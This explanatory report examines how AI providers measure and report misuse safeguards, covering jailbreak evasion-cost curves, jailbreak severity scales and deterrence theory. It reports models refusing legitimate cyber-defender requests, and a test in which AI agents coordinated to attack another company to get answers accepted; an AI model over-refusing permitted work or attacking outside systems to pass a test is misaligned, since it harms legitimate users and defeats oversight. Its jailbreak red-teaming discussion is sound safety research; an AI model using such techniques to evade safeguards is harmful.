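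A provider might get more independence by comparing its own monitoring with tips from outside partners, although partners may also notice only the more conspicuous misusers. It would have to keep the two searches separate. If monitoring leads the provider to close an account on Monday, a partner is less likely to notice that user on Tuesday, which reduces the overlap regardless of how well either search detects misuse. Running both searches on the same stored records avoids this problem, if the partner's information allows it.

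### Measuring an attacker's effort

Both methods produce a percentage, but a determined attacker doesn't stop after a fixed number of requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes measuring how long attackers take to get past the safeguards.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone would need for a particular kind of attack. Members of a red team then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order. The provider grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. Plotting the requests fulfilled against the time spent produces a safeguard evasion cost curve for each attacker.

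The shape of the curve can show differences in danger that a failure count misses. One tester might get no requests answered for 45 hours, then find a universal jailbreak and get ten answered in the next five. Another might need a new trick for each request and get one answered every five hours. After 50 hours both have ten answers, but the universal jailbreak is much more dangerous because its finder could probably get the next ten almost immediately and could share the technique.

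Account bans complicate the test, since people who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider leave accounts open during the main test, tell testers each time it would have banned them, and add a time penalty each time. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes six hours and the provider would have banned a tester four times, it adds 24 hours to the tester's time. Experts adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

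The test also has to account for how often the provider repairs its safeguards. In the paper's example, the provider updates them against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a real misuser could use only about three answers a day. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update, which would make the safeguards look worse than they are. During the test, the provider therefore updates them after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

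The curve is only informative if the testers try hard. Clymer and colleagues want providers to hire people with a record of evading safeguards and pay them a wage plus a bonus for success. The testers should not own shares in the company, because a failed safeguard could delay a release and cost them money. They should also have at least the information and resources a misuser would have, including a budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets. The misuser in the paper is a novice with less than $30,000. Good results against more skilled testers would be reassuring about novices, but would not show that the safeguards can stop a government's hackers.

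A curve measured before release can also go out of date, because many more people start looking for jailbreaks after release and may share what they find. The paper proposes that testing continue for as long as the model is available, and that the provider correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Its method uses the curves to estimate how many people the extra effort would deter, but the paper warns that this estimate is highly uncertain. It also acknowledges that the approach works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are too many routes to harm for any set of requests to represent them all.

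FAR.AI measured how much money it took to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. Using publicly documented techniques, it spent roughly $58 to find one on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those models above $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* limits this result to the scope of FAR.AI's testing.

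That limit matters because, within a week, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentioned a jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's result is still useful for comparing models, because FAR.AI attacked all four in the same way. However, $14,200 is the cost of an unsuccessful search, and someone with a better idea might spend much less.

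### Testing with and without the safeguards

A provider that tests a model only with its safeguards on cannot tell a strong safeguard from a weak model. Suppose the model completes 4% of a set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards on. If it completes 80% with them off, the safeguards have removed 95% of its ability to help. If it completes only 5% with them off, they have removed 20%, and the low result is mostly due to the model's lack of skill.

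*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report safety evaluation results both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). It sets out four possible combinations of the two results.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the authors conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities | Refuses consistently | Minimal risk; probably safe even to release the weights |
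| No dangerous capabilities | Often complies | Possibly safe now, but later models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous capabilities | Refuses consistently | Possibly safe to offer online with restrictions; unsafe to release the weights |
| Dangerous capabilities | Often complies | Not safe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

The pre-mitigation result approximates the worst case, in which someone defeats every safeguard or steals the model. It can be too low if testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. The post-mitigation result is a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because no red team can try every jailbreak.

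A provider can also measure a single layer by comparing how often attacks succeed with and without it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Anthropic tested one version of its classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, a reduction of about 95%. If Anthropic had published only the 4.4%, readers couldn't have told how much of the protection came from the classifiers.

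When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, few gave results both with and without safeguards, though OpenAI's report on its o1 model did. Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities using a "low-refusal" version of its model but did not define how rarely it refused, while Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta wrote one sentence about weapons risks from Llama 3.1 and did not specify which version it had tested. Those models are now old, but a figure is still ambiguous whenever a company publishes it without describing the version tested.

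One argument against publishing everything is that a detailed account of what a model can do without safeguards might interest attackers. Bowen and colleagues accept that security may justify some secrecy, but suggest that companies at least publish whether the model crossed a stated threshold and give the details to approved government bodies.

In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It provides a more detailed template for the pre-mitigation half of the comparison. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded the test, which version of the model they used, and how they tried to draw out the model's full ability. They also report how people performed on the same test, where such a comparison exists, and how the results affected their conclusions about risk.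 A model report that follows STREAM would let outsiders judge whether the model is dangerous, but they would need separate evidence about whether its safeguards work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published principles for gathering that evidence. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, built their example around its five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which people they must stop and from doing what.
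2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Test them and document the evidence.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
5. Explain whether the evidence and the plan are good enough to meet the original requirement.

Most published refusal rates belong to the third step. Without the first step, a reader cannot tell whether a 98% refusal rate is a success, because the remaining 2% may be harmless for one kind of misuse and disastrous for another. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends finding measurements that let a company set thresholds for a given level of risk. For example, a company could decide not to release a model if skilled testers find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. Choosing that number before the test would make it harder to explain away a bad result.

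### How serious was the failure?

None of these rates reflects how serious each failure was. A dispute over one failure in June 2026 showed why severity matters. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access to it. AI Frontiers describes the alleged jailbreak as narrow.

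Anthropic restored access and published a draft scale for rating such failures in early July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports. The company wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for discussing how serious a jailbreak is. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
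| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor chooses a level by adding up the jailbreak's scores on the four factors described earlier, which Anthropic calls capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

If a jailbreak lets attackers do no more than their existing tools allow, its capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it if, for instance, no repair is likely soon or a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. The ban on lowering the level limits how far a provider can play down its own failures, although the provider can still influence the result when it chooses the scores.

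The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 if someone used it to find Log4Shell today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

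Grading jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it makes trends hard to interpret. A provider could report fewer serious jailbreaks each year because attackers' other tools had improved, even if its safeguards had not. Publishing a technique can also change its grade. A technique can score zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, then get the full score once it is public.

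In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework that it hopes all providers will use. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores four factors, divided between severity and likelihood, from zero to three. The factors closely match Anthropic's, and capability gain again limits the final rating. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but companies should deal with it through their usual policies and security ratings. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the first version in the meantime.

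Both frameworks cover only hacking, and they grade only jailbreaks that someone has found. A company still has to report how thoroughly its red team searched, because a list with no critical jailbreaks could result from strong safeguards or a short search.

### The cost of false positives

Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate use, sometimes much more for a small gain in detection. In the example of a million conversations, suppose stricter monitoring raises the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The provider catches five more harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 9,000 more legitimate ones. These extra false flags mainly take up staff time if a flag only sends a conversation to a reviewer, but they interrupt legitimate users if a flag blocks the answer.

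Anthropic makes this kind of choice with what it calls a "safety margin", a group of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives to catch more harmful requests. This affects security professionals most, because checking a system for weaknesses can look much like preparing to attack it.

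*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study in which the AI company Scale measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from cyber defenders. The data came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. All 2,390 interactions came from defenders, so every refusal was a false positive. Models refused about 290 of the requests (12.2%) outright. They also gave some answers too vague to use, which this figure excludes.

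The refusal rate varied widely between tasks. It was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for looking for vulnerabilities, 18.9% for responding to an attack and zero for reading system logs. A competition with more log analysis would have produced a lower average refusal rate with the same safeguards.

Models were also 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". When the researchers removed statements that the work was authorised from prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that the models treated a claim of permission as a sign that the task was dangerous.

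Students defending systems under attack probably ask for more alarming things than an ordinary IT department does, so the 12.2% does not apply to all defenders. The study also counted refusals, not the delays or break-ins that may have followed. It still shows that a false positive rate can mislead if the provider measures it on easy requests. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 refused less than 1% of harmless but sensitive requests. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and requests were different, but a security team would learn more from a test on work like its own.

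One way to prevent selective reporting is to measure risky answers and unnecessary refusals in the same test. Scale Labs' *Fortress* contains more than 1,000 harmful prompts written by experts, covering weapons, political violence and crime, and pairs each with a harmless one. It scores every model on both measures. A model that refused every prompt would get the best possible score for risky answers but the worst possible score for unnecessary refusals.

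Better rules could also reduce both kinds of error. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intent. The provider would consider how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and complex that attack is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make the request. If a request is common, a rule that catches a few attackers can also block thousands of legitimate users, as in the example of a million conversations.

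### What a published rate needs

A reader can interpret a published rate if the provider also gives these facts:

- what it counted (conversations, accounts or test requests) and how many there were;
- whether the harmful cases came from real use or from tests, and how it found or chose them;
- the date, the version of the model and which safeguards were on;
- who attacked the safeguards, with what skills, information, time and money, and how many attempts they had;
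- what counted as a failure, who judged it and how serious the worst one was;
- what the model could do without safeguards, or at least whether it crossed a stated threshold;
- the false positive rate at the same settings, and the kind of legitimate requests behind it;
- the margin of error and any likely blind spots.

These facts need not take up much space. Instead of announcing that its safeguards "block 98% of harmful requests", an imaginary provider could write:

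"In August, six paid outside testers spent 50 hours each attacking our current model with every safeguard on except account bans. They could try each of 300 requests about biological weapons as often as they liked, and they got useful answers to six. Without safeguards, the model gave useful answers to 270 of the requests. Our staff graded the answers and judged the worst failure to be a technique that worked for four requests. At the same settings, the safeguards blocked 0.5% of 20,000 legitimate requests from university biologists. All the tests were in English, and new kinds of attack may succeed more often."

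That paragraph contains no attack method, but a would-be misuser could learn from it that skilled people working for 300 hours got six useful answers, which might discourage or encourage them.

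## Why might a belief about safeguards stop someone from trying?

Whether a result like that discourages a would-be misuser depends on what they hope to gain, the time and resources an attempt would take, and how likely they think the provider is to catch them. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) combines considerations like these into an economic account of crime. It assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

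### The expected gain from an attempt

Suppose success is worth 100 to someone, and an attempt costs 5 in time and effort. If the safeguards catch the attempt, the person gets nothing and also loses 20, perhaps because the provider bans an account they use for other things. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the expected gain is:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* − 5

At a 50% chance of getting caught, the person expects to gain 35, so the attempt looks worthwhile. At 90%, they expect to lose 13. The break-even point is 95 ÷ 120, or about 79%, and above that the person is better off not trying. If getting caught meant losing 400, perhaps because it led to prosecution, the break-even point would fall to 95 ÷ 500, or 19%.

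Deterrence here depends on the person's own estimate of *p*, the perceived detection rate. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on the economics of crime defines the probability in Becker's formula as subjective. But Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, pointed out that Becker's conclusions about penalties rely on people knowing the true chance. They doubted that most drivers would know it if the chance of a ticket were 2.74% for double-parking and 0.89% for speeding.

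Bebchuk and Kaplow showed that a mistake of a given size about the chance of getting caught matters more when the penalty is large. In their model, half of all people overestimate the chance and half underestimate it by the same amount. With a penalty of 500 and a 2% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 10, and people who misjudge the chance by one percentage point expect 5 or 15. With a penalty of 100 and a 10% chance, the expected penalty is still 10, but the same mistake moves it only to 9 or 11. In the misuse example, someone who overestimates the detection rate by ten percentage points expects to gain 12 less if the penalty is 20, and 50 less if it is 400.

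Bebchuk and Kaplow assume that people's estimates are right on average, so their model does not cover cases where people consistently overestimate a provider's safeguards.

### Whose decision would a published figure change?

A published figure stops someone only if it moves their estimate of the chance of getting caught past their break-even point. If the penalty for getting caught is 20, raising the estimate from 75% to 85% is enough to stop them, but raising it from 30% to 60% is not, because the attempt still looks worthwhile. A report that lowers the estimate also matters only if it crosses the break-even point. If the penalty is 400, lowering the estimate from 90% to 60% still leaves them unwilling to try.

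The break-even point also depends on how much the person wants to succeed. The table keeps the cost of an attempt at 5.

| Value of success | Break-even rate if getting caught costs 20 | Break-even rate if getting caught costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 79% | 19% |
| 300 | 92% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 71% |

When a provider publishes a safeguard failure, deterrence weakens only among people whose break-even points lie between their old and new estimates. If there are few such people, whether a report is honest or flattering has little effect on deterrence.

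The table also shows why an account ban deters people only if they think detection is very likely. Someone who values success at 1,000 will try unless they think the safeguards catch about 98% of attempts. The loss from a ban may be less than 20 if the person opened the account only to misuse it. Becker's work implies that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly. A provider can't do this alone, because it has no power to fine or imprison anyone.

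Deterrence also depends on when the provider catches the person. The example assumes that a person who gets caught gains nothing, which fits a classifier that blocks the answer. In Becker's formula, offenders keep what they gained even if they are caught. This fits offline monitoring better, because the user already has the answer. The expected gain becomes 100 − 20 × *p* − 5, which is still 75 when detection is certain, so a ban would not deter this person at any detection rate. A penalty of 400 would deter them if they thought the chance of getting caught was above about 24%. Someone who needs months of help falls between the two cases, since they would lose most of what they hoped to gain if they were banned in the first week.

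Requiring more effort can also deter people. If the effort of an attempt is valued at 50 instead of 5, the break-even point with the smaller penalty falls from 79% to 42%. *When the Winning Move is Not to Play* (Heitzenrater, Taylor and Simpson, 2015) applies the same kind of calculation to an email scammer who doesn't know which recipients will recognise the fraud. Sending the email takes almost no effort, so the scam stays worthwhile until a large share of recipients seem likely to see through it or waste the scammer's time. A single request to a chatbot takes similarly little effort, which makes casual attempts hard to deter.

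### Deterrence before and during an attempt

*Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009), a paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes strategic, operational and tactical deterrence. Heitzenrater and colleagues summarise these levels and apply them to computer security.

Strategic deterrence makes a whole method look less useful for reaching a goal. A group planning an attack might decide that chatbots are not worth relying on. Operational deterrence leads people to abandon a particular operation. The same group might still think chatbots are useful but drop a plan that depends on one provider's model. Tactical deterrence happens after an attack has begun, as when someone who has lost two accounts and received only refusals decides to stop.

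A provider's published results can influence the first two decisions. Someone deciding whether to continue has their own experience to go on, and a series of refusals will probably persuade them more than a system card. A provider with weak safeguards and a strong reputation might therefore put people off starting, but would have trouble discouraging those who started anyway. According to Heitzenrater and colleagues, Morral and Jackson argue similarly that a more complex attack is less appealing because it uses more resources and leaves more traces, but that an obstacle that is trivial to overcome won't deter anyone for long.

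E-International Relations quotes Morral and Jackson as saying that counterterrorism policies deter mainly through their effects on "terrorist views of utilities, disutilities, and uncertainty". Uncertainty can deter because attackers may avoid a method if they can't judge its chances of success. A detailed report on safeguards could reduce that uncertainty even if it showed that the safeguards worked well.

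Deterrence by punishment also requires what security researchers call attribution, which means working out who carried out the attack. The 19% break-even point was based on a penalty of 400 following every detection. If the person thinks the provider has only a one in ten chance of identifying them, and expects otherwise to lose only an account worth 20, the average loss from getting caught is 58 and the break-even point rises to 60%.

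Deterrence by denial does not depend on attribution. A classifier can block an answer even when the provider can't identify the user, and a person who expects the block has less reason to ask, even if they are confident of staying anonymous. Heitzenrater and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of attribution has held back thinking about deterrence in computer security, so they treat deterrence and attribution separately. The distinction helps providers because they control what their models answer but often don't know who their users are.

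### How the uplift model calculates risk

Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" that uses red-team results to estimate uplift, the additional harm that people cause because an AI model is available to them. The estimate covers novices who attempt one kind of large-scale attack.

Experts first estimate the number of attempts in a year. A project counts as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it, because the calculation assumes that shorter projects never succeed. The experts then estimate how long people will keep working before they give up.

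The next step is to estimate the chance of success for each amount of time invested, first with no AI model and then with a model that has no safeguards. Safeguard evasion cost curves from red-teaming show how much time the safeguards add. Suppose a person using a model without safeguards would have a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If getting the same requests past the safeguards takes another 45 days, the person needs 75 days to have the same chance.

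The final step multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage from a successful attack:

Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *s*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *s*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time people spend. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no AI model.

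The following table uses invented numbers. There are 100 attempts a year, and the safeguards double the time needed to make the same progress with the AI model.

| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance of success with no AI model | With an unprotected model | With a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 180 days | 10 | 3% | 15% | 6% |
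| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.6** | **3.9** | **1.2** |

The safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 3.9 to 1.2 a year. Since 0.6 would have happened without any AI model, the uplift falls from 3.3 to 0.6. All of this reduction comes from lost time. The same 100 people make an attempt, and each works for as long as they would have anyway, but makes less progress.

Clymer and colleagues' calculation does not account for people who decide against trying because they expect to fail, although they write that barriers "dissuade" misuse. They assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that an AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. The provider in their example may report the worst users to the authorities, but the calculation counts a ban only as lost time and leaves out any fear of the police.

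The uplift model therefore doesn't account for a provider's reputation. It would assign the same risk to two providers with equally strong safeguards, even if everyone believed that one caught every misuser and the other caught none.

When Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, they make the same assumption, that people attempt misuse no more often than before. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so they conclude that a provider could safely take one month to respond. If news of the jailbreak attracted new people, the risk could pass the limit sooner. In the invented example above, a universal jailbreak would eventually raise the expected number of successes from 1.2 to 3.9 a year, or to 7.8 if attempts also doubled.

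Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a provider can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The estimated number of attempts would be conservative if experts estimated how many people would try to misuse a model they believed had no safeguards. Deterrence could then only make the true risk lower than the estimate. If the experts instead counted attempts made while the safeguards had a good reputation, their estimate could become too low once that reputation suffered.

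### Adding beliefs to the uplift model

The detection rate people perceive could affect both how many of them try and how long they persist. Someone would try only if they believed the detection rate was below their break-even point, the rate above which an attempt stops being worthwhile to them. Once they started, they might give up early after losing an account or keep going after hearing about a new jailbreak. Their chance of success for a given amount of work would still depend on the real safeguards.

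With this change, the calculation could show both a harm and a benefit of accurate reporting. Suppose publishing a failure raises the number of attempts by 10% but also leads to repairs that cut each attempt's chance of success by 20%. The expected number of successes would fall by 12%.

The calculation would also have to include what people do instead if they decide against using the protected model. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the table decide against it, and these 20 are a typical mix of patient and impatient people. If all 20 give up their plans, the expected number of successes falls from 1.2 to 0.96. If they continue without AI, it falls to 1.08. If they all move to an equally capable model with no safeguards, it rises to 1.74, so deterring them makes things worse. Morral and Jackson discuss a similar problem in counterterrorism, which they call "risk transfer", where deterring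 an attack on one target increases the danger to another.

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models beliefs about detection, but the potential attackers are AI agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test coordinated on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Graber uses a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the group as a whole instead of to particular members. Each agent weighs the better chance of getting its test answer accepted if it attacks against the perceived risk of termination. In the model, raising that perceived risk makes an attack less likely. This result concerns software pursuing a test score and is not evidence of how people respond to the prospect of a ban.

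### Does the account fit people who don't calculate?

Few people work out a break-even point before typing a request, but Becker wrote that his approach assumes neither perfect knowledge nor "lightning-fast calculation". It assumes only that some people become less willing to try as getting caught seems more likely. He noted that practically all theories of crime agree on this, but the effect could be substantial or negligible. A provider deciding what to publish needs to know how large the effect is, and cannot learn that from the theory.

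People who act on impulse also probably don't read system cards. Someone who never considers getting caught acts as if the detection rate were zero, whatever the provider has published. A refusal or an on-screen warning, such as ChatGPT's message to users who try to generate child abuse images, is more likely to reach them. Others may estimate their chance of being caught from the few cases they know about. Bebchuk and Kaplow mention a model by the economist Raaj Sah in which people base their estimates on such limited observations.

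The expected-gain account is more plausible for the long weapons projects that most concern Anthropic, because people who work on something for months have time to compare methods and reconsider. They are also more likely to look up how well a provider's safeguards work. Publicity may therefore mostly influence a small group of patient people and have little effect on the much larger number who type something harmful in a moment of anger.

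### Can anything deter an ideologue?

A committed ideologue may value success so highly that ordinary penalties hardly matter. If they value success at 10,000 and getting caught at −400, they break even when the chance of getting caught is about 96%. Someone willing to die may not see prison as much of a penalty.

Many experts have doubted that deterrence works on terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager, 2024) cites the international relations scholar Richard Betts, who wrote that deterrence has limited effectiveness in modern counterterrorism, and a RAND study that described it as too limiting and naive for the war on terrorism. The George W. Bush administration took the same view in its National Security Strategy.

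The paper *Global Counterterrorism* argues that pessimism about deterring terrorists rests on a mistaken belief that terrorist groups are irrational. A person can hold extreme aims and still care which method is most likely to achieve them. Even someone who does not fear punishment has reason to avoid wasting months on a method they expect to fail. Deterrence by denial could therefore affect an ideologue whom no penalty would stop, although that person would probably switch methods rather than abandon their aims.

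An ideologue may also need help from less committed people. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, think that fanatical terrorists may be impossible to deter but that other members of a terrorist system may be open to influence. In a plot involving AI, such a person might be a technically skilled friend who would help with the chatbot but does not want to go to prison. A credible chance of punishment could deter the friend and leave the ideologue without the necessary skills. This would not work against people acting alone, such as the novices in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model.

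Israel's experience offers some support for deterrence by denial. *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (Kirchofer, 2017) describes the country as relatively successful at using repeated denial to discourage attacks by armed groups as well as states. But Israel also punished attackers and pressed others to restrain groups it could not easily reach, so it is hard to tell how much denial achieved on its own. A chatbot provider also has few comparable ways to apply pressure.

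### People who enjoy the challenge

Some people try to get past safeguards because they enjoy it. Becker's formula covers them because it includes psychological rewards as well as money. However, a safeguard's reputation for strength could make beating it more rewarding for these people, since they would take little pride in beating one that everyone considers weak.

A person might value success at 200 times the perceived detection rate. Making an attempt still reduces the payoff by 5, and getting caught reduces it by another 20. If this person thinks the safeguards catch 10% of attempts, success is worth 20 and the expected gain is 11. At 45%, success is worth 90 and the expected gain rises to about 36. An attempt stops looking worthwhile only above about 87%. A provider that raised its perceived detection rate from 10% to 45% would make its model more attractive to this person, while deterring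 others with lower break-even points.

Enjoying risk differs from enjoying difficulty and has a different effect. Someone who likes risk would rather take a 10% chance of losing 400 than lose 40 for certain. Becker showed that such a person responds more to an increase in the chance of getting caught than to an equal percentage increase in the penalty. This helps a provider, which can improve detection more easily than it can increase penalties.

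People who jailbreak models for the challenge may not want to hurt anyone, but any universal jailbreak they share reduces the time every other attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The provider in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore pays people who report jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay.

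## What do other fields show about perceived and actual detection?

Theory doesn't settle how strongly people respond to the chance of getting caught, but researchers have measured the response among young offenders, taxpayers and hackers. A provider can count on its reputation to deter misuse only if people offend less when they think detection is more likely, and if a message can change their behaviour without a change in the actual detection rate. A study can support one of these claims without testing the other. For example, if crime falls after a city puts more police on its streets, people may have feared arrest more, but arrest had also become more likely, so the fall doesn't show whether a message alone would have worked.

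### Does the fear of getting caught reduce crime?

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises the criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research, says that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the punishment does. Even a very harsh punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught. Nagin's later chapter *Deterrence* specifies that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of what follows.

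Given this finding, real offenders probably respond less to a harsher penalty than the expected-gain calculation implies, in which raising the penalty from 20 to 400 lowered the break-even point from 79% to 19%. The finding is more encouraging for providers, which have little power to punish but can try to look vigilant. However, apprehension in this research usually means that the police have identified someone, while a banned user who never gave a real name may lose only an account.

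Lochner, an economist, studied young people's beliefs about their own chance of arrest. Those who saw a lower chance of arrest were more likely to commit crimes later. After an arrest, young people thought another was more likely and committed fewer crimes.

Both patterns fit deterrence theory, but neither comes from an experiment. A teenager who expects to get away with theft may also be bolder or better at stealing than one who doesn't. An arrest can also lead to angry parents, a court date and perhaps detention, any of which could reduce offending without changing the perceived chance of getting caught.

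### Do people know the true rate?

In 2005, Gary Kleck and three co-authors tested whether people's beliefs about punishment match reality. They interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone and compared the answers with official records, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck*. If people knew the local risks, residents of stricter counties should have given higher estimates, but the researchers generally found no detectable relationship between the estimates and the records. People with a criminal past were no more accurate than anyone else. In a later essay, *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, Kleck defended the claim that the association between perceived and actual risk is negligible.

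*Arrested Development*, another essay on deterrence, lists several studies that looked for a link between actual and perceived risk and found none. It also quotes Nagin's earlier warning that policy cannot deter crime through people's perceptions unless it can change them. If AI users are equally ill-informed, a provider with weak safeguards could keep a strong reputation for some time, and one that improved its safeguards might gain no extra deterrence, even if it published the improvement.

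The county study compared places at one time, so it could not show how people react when they hear that something has changed. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* reports that some researchers see the mismatch as a challenge to deterrence theory, while others consider it misleading and uninformative. The paper applies "coherent arbitrariness" to this dispute, an idea from behavioural economics that people may choose a starting number almost at random but still respond sensibly to changes. Someone might put the chance of arrest at 60% when it is really 10%, and still become more careful after hearing about a new police camera.

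Offenders can also learn about the risk of being caught from their own experience. The Pathways to Desistance project followed more than 1,300 serious juvenile offenders for seven years after their convictions (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*). Anwar and Loughran (2011) used its data to measure how much an arrest changes an offender's estimate of that risk. The estimate rose by about 5% per arrest on average, according to Schubert and Mulvey's *On Deterrence*. If this means 5% of the earlier estimate, someone who had put the chance at 40% would put it at 42% after an arrest.

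The same offenders lowered their estimates when they got away with a crime. These were young people with serious convictions, so first-time offenders may not change their estimates by the same amount. Thomas, Loughran and Piquero extended the model in *Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating* because earlier research had found that sanctions affect some people more than others.

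A chatbot gives users feedback much faster than the police give offenders. A user who is refused knows within seconds, and one who received useful help and still has an account a month later has some reason to think nobody noticed. Each failure can therefore weaken a provider's reputation with someone who has already shown an interest in misuse, even if the public never hears about it.

Kasper and Alm found a similar effect in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*. They varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Participants complied more after an audit that found a large share of it, but an audit that found little left them less compliant than no audit at all. The stakes in a laboratory game are much lower than those of a real tax bill, but the result suggests that weak safeguards could encourage misuse, because people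 who test them could conclude that it is safe.

### Letters from the tax office

Tax authorities have run some of the best experiments on messages, because they can send different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers and then see how much each one pays. In 1995, Minnesota sent 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers a letter saying it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod and colleagues, 2001) compared them with taxpayers who had not received the letter.

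People on low and middle incomes who received a warning increased their tax payments from the previous year by more than the comparison group did. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade, such as people with income from self-employment or farming. It was not statistically significant among people without such income who also did not pay estimated tax. Employers report wages to the government, so many workers have little hidden income and little reason to react to a warning.

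By contrast, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) found in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* that high earners' reported income fell sharply relative to the comparison group. They suggested that these taxpayers might treat an audit as a negotiation. If so, someone who is certain of an audit has a reason to start with a low figure and leave room to bargain. Slemrod said in the University of Michigan article *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders* that the high earners had not simply hired professional help after getting the letter, since most of them already used tax preparers.

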